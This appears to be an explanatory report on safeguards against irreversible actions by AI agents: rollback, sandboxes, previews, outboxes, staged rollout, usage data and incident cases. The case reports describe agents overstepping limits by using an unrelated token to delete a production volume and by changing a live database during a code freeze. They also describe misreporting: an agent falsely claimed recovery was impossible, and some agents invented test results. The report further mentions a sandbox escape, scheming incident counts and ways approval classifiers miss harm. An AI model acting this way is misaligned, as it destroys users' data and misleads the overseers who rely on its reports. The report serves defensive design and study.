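Rollback can erase an agent's record of what it has done. Suppose a system saves an agent's state, the agent pays a supplier, and something then goes wrong. The system returns the agent to the saved state, in which the invoice is still recorded as unpaid. The supplier has the money, but the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the saved state is intact and the rollback works as specified.

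A crash can have the same effect if the agent stops before storing the payment confirmation. This is a form of the output commit problem. According to *Safe to Resume?*, no general mechanism ensures that an agent's saved states and arbitrary effects on outside services always change together.

In an experiment using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B, *ACRFence* (2026) found that the agent committed the same operation twice in all 10 trials in which the system restored an earlier state, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. Ten trials with one model show that the problem is real, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

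AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by restoring the steps before the saved state from a log instead of running them again, so a payment among those steps happens only once. If the agent made a payment after the saved state, however, the rollback removes the record of it from the restored context. The agent's note about the failed attempt could mention the payment, but the note is a summary and may leave it out.

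If every payment request has a unique reference number, some outside services can detect a repeated request and refuse to pay twice. But this fails if the restored agent treats the payment as new and gives it a new number. A safer design would keep the reference number and the result in a record that rollback does not change, and check that record before any payment. This would prevent the second payment, but if the first one went to the wrong supplier, the firm would still have to ask for its money back.

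## Tests of holding effects back: sandboxes, previews and staged rollout

A firm can cancel a payment that has not yet gone out. Designers can create similar opportunities to cancel an action by letting the agent work on a copy, showing a change before applying it, queuing outgoing messages and payments, delaying deletions, or applying a change to a few records before the rest.

### Working on a copy

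The system first copies the data into a sandbox, and the agent makes all its changes there. A person or a program then compares the copy with the original, and the system applies the differences to the real data only if they pass. Until it does, any merge, overwrite or deletion can be undone. In the duplicate-records job, the agent could make every merge on a copy of the database. If it merged a father and his son into one customer, the firm would discard the copy and lose only the time spent.

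Discarding a copy can also be more reliable than cleaning up the original. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a system, also called Cordon, that keeps an agent's changes in a copy until it has checked them. The 15 trials were based on five jobs in which an agent makes a bad change to some files. Cordon removed the bad change completely, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary commands for discarding changes left a median of 73 differences behind, and the work could not continue in any trial. When a command that deletes leftover files was added, the work could continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because the Git commands did not restore altered file permissions.

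Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a simpler arrangement. The agent works on the real folder, but the system copies the folder before any command that might change something. If the command reports a failure, the system restores the copy, which worked in all 20 attempts. If the command reports success, the system deletes the copy, so a command that deleted the wrong folder without an error would leave nothing to restore.

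Copying also increased the time needed to install a software package in a 250-megabyte project from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 percent, but these times imply 39 percent. At 1.82 seconds per copy, 500 calls that each needed one would take 15 minutes longer, a far greater delay than with DeltaBox.

Work on a copy can pass every check and still go wrong on the real system. A copy of a customer database may have no live workflows attached, so testing on it wouldn't reveal that a merge stops the reminders about an unpaid invoice. The real database also keeps changing while the agent works on the copy.

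A sandbox protects only while its boundary holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got past their sandbox's boundary and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for the evaluation organisation METR.

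### Previewing a change

A preview lists what an action would do before the action changes anything. In the duplicate-records job, the agent would list each pair it plans to merge, with the primary record and the resulting values. A person or a program checks the list, and a second command carries out exactly the listed merges. The merges are just as permanent, but the reviewer can first correct choices that the original plan left to the agent.

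The list describes the data as they were when the agent made the list. If it contains 100 pairs, and there is a 1 percent chance for each pair that somebody edits one of its records before the merging starts, the chance that at least one entry is out of date is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

The system therefore has to compare each record with the preview immediately before acting and skip any pair that has changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues build a similar check into the program that holds the access key. Cordon also writes a list of the file changes it is about to apply and applies them only if the list still matches the changes waiting in the copy.

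A preview can also be incomplete. The list of merges would omit the cancelled reminders unless the program that produced it accounted for HubSpot's workflow rules. Many scripts have no preview, and the practical way to find out what they do is to run them on a copy.

### Queueing outgoing effects

Running the agent on a copy of the firm's files does not hold back an email, because the recipient is outside the copy. The system can instead put the email in a queue, often called an outbox. The agent continues working while the waiting messages are checked, and the system sends those that pass. The queue can also hold payments and public posts, and anyone with access to it can cancel an item before it goes out.

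Queueing works less well when the agent needs a response to one action before it can take the next. An agent that books a hotel may need the confirmation before it can choose a train. If the booking waits in the queue, the agent has to stop or guess the outcome and continue. Once the system releases the request, the effect reaches an outside party, and the system can only compensate for it.

Cordon combines an outbox with its working copy and checks both together at the end of a task. This follows the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), under which a task commits only if its required conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

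Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so the check can trace the message back to the logs even if the agent has reworded the text.

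The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that lead to a forbidden effect, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the effect happened in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

The comparison favours Cordon in some respects. The 45 cases pair nine kinds of defence with five kinds of harm, so each case tested one defence alone, while a firm would normally combine several. Chen and colleagues also wrote the workflows and the rules that Cordon enforces. Cordon would presumably allow a wrong merge that broke none of those rules.

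Cordon did not measurably reduce agents' performance on ordinary tasks. On parts of two standard benchmarks, agents completed 90 and 100 percent of tasks with Cordon, and 87.5 and 100 percent without it. On the 45 risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the test setup approved every held action, and fell to 23.6 seconds when it rejected them, because rejection ended many runs early.

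After a crash, Cordon does not resend a message or payment that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This guards against paying twice, but someone may have to investigate whether a payment went through. This protection covers only effects that pass through the outbox. Cordon either blocks tools it does not support or records that they fall outside its protection, which does not retract any message they have sent.

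### Blocking a call that has no way back

A system can also refuse an irreversible call outright. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. For every tool, a person first writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions, and what is lost. The program then searches these entries for a sequence of undoing steps and scores each step from 0 to 1.

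An exact inverse usually scores close to 1, a compensating action scores less, and an irreversible action or an effect on an outside party scores 0. The whole sequence of undoing steps gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. Some compensable actions therefore pass. The program does not test the undoing steps, so a wrong entry can let an irreversible call through.

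The researchers tested POLAR on six fairly small or older models in simulated customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and setting. They measured the average task score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Models that scored higher with POLAR | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

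POLAR improved the score in 8 of the 18 combinations. The two models with the highest airline scores without POLAR both scored lower with it. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they affect somebody outside the system, but a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants that effect. When the user has asked for something permanent, reversibility is a poor test of whether the agent should act.

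Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an undoing sequence. When the researchers let POLAR accept only exact inverses, it blocked nearly every change, because none of the airline tools had an exact inverse on the list. The tested model's score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 rise with the full system in the same set of experiments. The researchers also had no independent labels for whether the 1,745 blocked calls would have done harm, so the test does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

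In *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), the decision depends more on the content of the call. The agent runs in a process that cannot access files, run commands or use tools. It can only propose an action to a second process, which checks the proposal and carries it out if it is approved. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. Pattern matching and a small classifier examine others, a separate language model judges what remains uncertain, and a person decides if that model cannot.

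Three language models refused all the attacks in preliminary tests, so Fokou bypassed the agent and fed 280 harmful calls into Parallax's checks. This simulates an agent that an attacker fully controls. With the default settings, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

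These results probably overstate how well Parallax works. Early tests revealed gaps, and Fokou added rules and 17 new attack patterns before the final run. Fifty legitimate actions are also too few to establish a false alarm rate of zero. If the true rate were 6 percent, Parallax would wrongly stop about 30 of every 500 legitimate calls, but a test of 50 would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

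Parallax's separate language model receives only the proposed action, not the conversation or the task, so, like Claude Code's classifier, it could not distinguish a correct merge from a wrong one. Parallax also checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. The same weakness let disguised deletions past the approvers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

### Delaying deletion

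With delayed deletion, the system marks a record as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a fixed period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it. This moves the commit point from the moment of the command to the end of the period, which might be 30 days later.

Cordon delays deletions only until the end of the task. In one test, a cleanup command would have deleted a large number of files, all inside the folder the agent was allowed to change. Cordon recorded the deletions without performing them, then discarded them because they exceeded its limit on the number of files. Such a limit would not have helped if the command had deleted one important file.

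A recycle bin protects data only if the agent can't also empty it, so someone else has to hold the permission to erase. It also covers only what the system treats as a deletion. Overwriting an address or merging two customer records destroys information without an ordinary deletion, so the system would have to save the old values separately.

Parallax takes a snapshot of a file before overwriting or deleting it. By default, it keeps at most 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrote a file in each of 500 calls would lose the first 400 snapshots before the job ended. Fokou reports no test of how well restoring files from the snapshots works.

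Hiding a record can also have immediate consequences. If the firm's delivery software skips hidden customers, a customer may miss a parcel on the first day, and restoring the record on the second day won't undo the missed delivery.

### Applying a change in growing batches

In a staged rollout, the system applies a change to a small batch, pauses so that someone can check the result, and continues with a larger batch only if nothing is wrong. The actions are still irreversible, but if the first check catches a mistake, the damage is limited to that small batch.

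Suppose an agent has to delete 10,000 customer records permanently, and a bad rule makes every deletion wrong. It deletes 10 records, then 100, then 1,000, and finally the remaining 8,890, with a pause before each larger batch. If each pause reveals the error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected loss is

10 + 100(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² + 8,890(1 − *p*)³.

If *p* is 0.8, the four terms are 10, 20, 40 and about 71, which add up to about 141 records instead of 10,000. About half of that total comes from the 0.8 percent chance that the error gets past all three pauses and the agent deletes everything.

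| Chance that a pause reveals the error | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19 records |
| 80% | 141 records |
| 50% | 1,421 records |
| 20% | 5,282 records |
| 0% | 10,000 records |

The expected loss depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. If the same reviewer runs the same check at every pause, a mistake that escapes the first check may escape them all. Suppose the check has an 80 percent chance of catching this kind of error at the first pause and otherwise never catches it. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,008 records, about 14 times as many as with independent checks.

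Small batches may also contain no errors. If one deletion in 100 is wrong, at random, the chance that every deletion is correct is 90 percent for the first 10 records and 33 percent for the first 110. A reviewer who checked every deleted record perfectly would still limit the loss to about 4 wrongly deleted records on average, instead of 100. But this works only if the early batches resemble the later ones. An agent that starts with the oldest accounts may not reach a difficult case until the last batch.

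The gain disappears when an error becomes visible only weeks later. Suppose the deleted records belong to customers who order a few times a year, and nobody notices the mistake until one of them calls. Hour-long pauses between batches are too short to reveal the error, so *P* is 0 and the firm loses all 10,000 records, as it would without pauses. Pausing for three weeks each time could restore the protection, but the job would take nine weeks. Delayed deletion is probably better here, because the agent can finish the same day and the firm can restore the records if it keeps them until such errors normally come to light.

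### Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a staged rollout that failed to reveal an error at Knight, a large American stockbroker. The software was an ordinary automated program, not an AI agent. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. It had to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. Beginning on 27 July, it installed it in stages, a few servers at a time on successive days. A technician missed one server. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

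The missed server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

The staged rollout could hardly have revealed the fault, because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August. Seven servers then handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders to the market without recording that they had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

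At that average rate, the server completed nearly 1,500 trades per second. By the reaction-time formula, even a five-minute response would have come after about 440,000 trades. Each trade involved another party, so Knight could not cancel it on its own, and the trading also moved the prices that other investors paid and received.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits and relied on people to notice a problem.

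According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the losses. In a staged rollout, someone had to check both that each stage had reached every intended server and that trading still looked normal.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old code in place there too. New customer orders then triggered the same fault on those servers.

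## What usage data show about agents at work

How much these safeguards matter depends on how often agents take irreversible actions in ordinary work and how closely people watch them. The most detailed data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers' agents. It drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, and on sessions in Claude Code.

### Irreversible actions in a million tool calls

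Claude rated the sampled calls because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading them. It judged 0.8 percent to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all sampled calls, about 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls, or one in every 125. That share alone is a poor measure of total harm, which also depends on how many calls agents make, how many of the irreversible ones are mistakes, and how much damage each mistake does. If 1 percent of the 8,000 were mistakes, the sample would contain 80 permanent errors. These would hardly matter if they were typing errors in emails, but a single deleted customer database could ruin a firm. Harm can also grow while the share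 falls. If agents made ten times as many calls and the share halved, there would be five times as many irreversible calls.

Counting by call also gives the most weight to jobs that take many calls. Suppose one agent books a hotel in 5 calls and another repairs a program in 495, and each makes one irreversible call. Then 0.4 percent of the calls are irreversible, even though both jobs include one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents jobs with long series of file edits.

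Rating errors have a large effect on such a rare category. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls it labelled irreversible would be errors. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 percent. Claude was given the conversation up to the sampled call, but not what the agent did next. So if an agent deleted a backup and later the original, the first deletion would have looked harmless.

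Some of the 8,000 calls may have had no real effect. Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade went through, and it believes many of the riskiest actions, such as stealing access keys, were security tests. Other groups of calls with high average risk included moving reactive chemicals in laboratories and installing fixes on live websites. The published groups leave out uses that only a few customers have, so a rare but dangerous use might not appear.

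### When people are involved

The 73 percent figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but the ratings of involvement were sometimes wrong. For example, a conversation can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating that message. Involvement "in some way" is also a much weaker condition than approval of a particular action. Only 2.78 percent of the n8n workflows included human review before an outside action.

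People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. People are therefore less involved in the tasks that probably leave the most sub-decisions to the agent.

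If irreversible calls were as likely as other calls to have a person involved, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible calls would have had no one involved. The real number could be lower if firms reserve human approval for dangerous actions, or higher if irreversible actions are more common in complex work.

In the Claude Code sessions, a turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. One in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in early October 2025. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat. At the earlier examples' rate of one call every two seconds, an agent could make about 22 calls in 45 seconds and 1,350 in 45 minutes. The 500-call duplicate-records job would take about 17 minutes, which would be an unusually long turn.

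The increase was gradual and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also growing more trusting and more ambitious.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions run without approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
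| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

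This argument is convincing for work that people can redo, but weaker for a merge or a payment, which may pass its commit point before the user sees it.

The reasons people interrupt also suggest that they seldom do it mainly to prevent damage. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17 percent came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but when Claude sorted the interruptions by reason, stopping danger was not among the common ones. The data also come from different people at different stages, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

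The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of the stops that Anthropic examined, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. Each such question creates an unplanned review checkpoint at a sub-decision. But the agent asks only if it notices that the decision is uncertain, so an agent that is sure a father and his son are one customer has no reason to ask.

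### Single prompts and whole plans

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it published figures on how Claude Code users respond to approval requests. Users approved 97 percent of prompts for single actions but rejected 39 percent of plans.

Many actions never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let shell commands run, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers who were tired of prompts were turning the checks off altogether. Adding prompts to an execution stage can therefore reduce the amount of review.

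A 97 percent approval rate could mean that people are careless or that most prompts are harmless. If 99 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them. An earlier figure from Anthropic, discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93 percent. The difference could come from more careless users, better agents or a change in which actions produce prompts.

The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of carelessness because every tester faced a dangerous command. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, and ordinary users also caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, they would reject only about 0.14 percent of all prompts because of danger. Users reject 3 percent of prompts, so they would have rejected the others for different reasons, perhaps because a command was unnecessary or they wanted to do the step themselves.

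Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, a difference that could have several explanations. Anthropic presents it as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before any work has started, while a prompt to approve a single action interrupts work in progress and may show a command they can't easily read.

But people can also reject a plan that is perfectly safe. They may prefer a different software library, want a smaller change, or realise on reading the plan that their request was unclear. Rejecting a plan costs little and often just means asking for a revision. A plan also combines many choices, and an objection to any of them can be enough. If a plan contained 16 choices, and a user had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each, the chance of rejection would be

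1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%.

The whole gap could therefore arise even if people read plans no more carefully than prompts. The calculation assumes that choices are independent, which real ones are not, and nobody has counted how many choices a typical plan contains. Still, the two rejection rates alone cannot measure attention. An experiment could measure attention by placing the same dangerous step in some plans and some single prompts, then comparing how often people notice it.

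Under either explanation, people use plan review to change what the agent will do, which supports putting a checkpoint there for the choices in the plan.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 percent under manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is the closest these data come to measuring actual damage. Anthropic used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Severity ratings ran from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counted as serious. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

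The scale combines the extent of harm with its permanence. Deleted database rows may be recoverable from a backup, so 6.3 percent is not the share of sessions with irreversible harm. Language models can also be unreliable raters. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), models classifying incident reports occasionally invent details, and their scores can cluster. If many scores fell close to 7, small rating errors would change the result considerably. However, Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, so the gap is less likely to result from the choice of cut-off.

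A bigger problem is that the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. If five sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the system flagged 79 sessions with manual approval and 208 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although the amount of harm would be the same. This could happen if, say, the system also flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt. Anthropic does not report the number of flagged sessions or the total number in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out. Harmful sessions per thousand sessions of similar work would be a better comparison.

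Counts of blocked actions have a similar weakness. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. But Anthropic's March evaluation found a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate, a session with 26 checked calls would have about a 10 percent chance of a block even if every call were harmless.

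### Other developers and public incident counts

Comparable data from other developers are hard to find. Anthropic cites two studies. An analysis of how people use Perplexity, an AI search company, found mostly productivity and learning tasks, and a survey of practitioners found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Neither study includes a share of irreversible actions to compare with the 0.8 percent. Agents built on other models may take more or fewer irreversible actions.

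Public reports of incidents cover more companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted incidents. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction.

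The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a sign of trouble and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, 30 of which scored 7 or higher.

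To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. But the researchers had chosen Claude from nine models using those same posts, so its score is probably a little too high.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion of the subject therefore doesn't easily explain the increase, but more use of agents could. According to Anthropic, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't know how many interactions took place, so they cannot say whether the average agent became more likely to misbehave.

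The incident count includes more than permanent damage, since an agent that invented test results counts the same as one that deleted a database. The researchers judged most of the harm to be limited, minor or easy to recover from, largely because agents worked with code and data that people could restore from backups. They also found permanent losses but did not give a total.

Reports on X are skewed towards dramatic events that users noticed, knew the agent had caused and were free to discuss. Users are far more likely to report a deleted drive than two customers' records that an agent quietly merged. The researchers expect the true number of incidents to be higher than their count, and the undercount is probably largest for errors that nobody notices.

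The centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported in August that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers. It recorded more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of all kinds and draws heavily on news reports, added only 148 entries from May to July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The totals differ because the two projects find and define incidents differently, so neither can serve as an estimate of how many occurred.

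Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems and benefits if the problem looks large, so the list is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for measuring how common such damage is.

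## Case reports: agents that deleted data in the middle of a task

Individual cases show better than incident counts how an agent comes to delete something that nobody asked it to delete. Five cases attracted wide attention between July 2025 and October 2026. The questions for each are what a person had approved, which sub-decision did the damage, how long the damage took, and what made it hard to undo. The evidence varies greatly. In the PocketOS case, both the customer and its provider published detailed accounts, while the most recent case may not have involved an agent at all.

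### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. In April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. To do this, it needed an API token, an access key that lets software send commands to Railway, the cloud provider from which PocketOS rented its storage. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

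PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, it also removed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the volume itself. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

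A person had approved a staging job, but nobody had approved a deletion. The agent caused the damage by choosing to delete a volume and to use a token meant for something else. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

This happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations and new accounts were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer PocketOS customers were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

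#### How the data came back

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that PocketOS had all its data again. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case a data centre fails. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel.

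Railway's control panel already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours so that users could change their minds. Railway's staff knew that the API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the control panel.

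How reversible the deletion was therefore depended on who held the copies. PocketOS could not undo it, and Railway's documentation described it as permanent, but Railway could restore the data from copies its customers could not access. This would be "hard to recover" in Waghmare and Sufi's classification. Restoring the data did not undo the disruption before then, and PocketOS presumably had to merge it with any bookings the rental firms had entered since Saturday.

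Railway has since changed the API so that deletions wait 48 hours, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. It intends to make clearer how much access each new token gives. These changes delay the commit point for deleting a whole volume, but they do not protect the data inside a database. In another Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a different customer who had mistakenly deleted part of a live database asked for the same rescue, and someone replied that the two situations were very different.

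#### Where the accounts disagree

Reports give two dates for the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page give 24 April, while Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives 25 April. Crane's own post supports 24 April, since he places the deletion on a Friday and calls 23 April "the day before our incident". He wrote the post the next day, which may explain the later date.

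The length of the outage is less clear. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery. But Crane gave 30 hours as the time he had waited for an answer about recovery, and his customers were already working again with the old backup when he wrote. About three days passed between the Friday afternoon and the announcement on 27 April.

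Crane and Railway also describe the token differently. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments, so every token gave full control. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but PocketOS had one that covered its whole account. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would have protected production if the two had separate volumes. But the token types Abdelwahab lists differ mainly in how much of an account they cover, so Crane may be right that he could not have created one that only changed web addresses.

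### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software for users. In July 2025 the agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the software until further notice. He had therefore approved no changes, and the agent's damaging sub-decision was to alter the live database anyway. It is unclear how long the deletion took.

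The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work in this case, according to the business magazine Fortune (2025). LatestLY, an Indian news site, quotes him as saying that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) reports that Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the database and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce false statements. According to a description quoted by The Stack, apparently from Replit's documentation, a rollback covers database changes as well as code edits.

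The main obstacle to recovery was therefore the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered, which might have led a user to give up on data that a rollback would restore. After a loss, the provider and its documentation are safer sources of advice than the agent that caused it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Tom's Hardware, the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin had declared the freeze only in words, so the agent could still change the database. Both changes address this weakness, since a freeze is reliable only if the system prevents the agent from making changes while the freeze is in effect.

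### DataTalks.Club, March 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In March 2026, writing as alexeyondata, he published *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, an account of how the agent Claude Code deleted the course platform while moving another of his websites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

Grigorev planned to move the existing site to Amazon's storage, transfer control of its web address, set up a new version on a secondary address, and switch over only when everything worked. This let him check the new site at each step. But a different site was in danger because he had decided that the two should share infrastructure. Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware, but he did not think a separate setup was worth the trouble and cost.

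Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that can create or delete whole collections of servers, databases and networks. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. It erased that system when it should only have removed duplicates. Rootly, a software vendor, later interviewed Grigorev, and its *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a series of small, reasonable-sounding decisions that ended with the agent running Terraform's "destroy" command.

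Terraform has a review checkpoint for such changes. The command "plan" lists the proposed changes, and "apply" makes them. Grigorev wrote that he had let Claude Code run both commands instead of reviewing the plan himself. One reader objected in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a thread started by dsr12 (2026), that the whole point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it.

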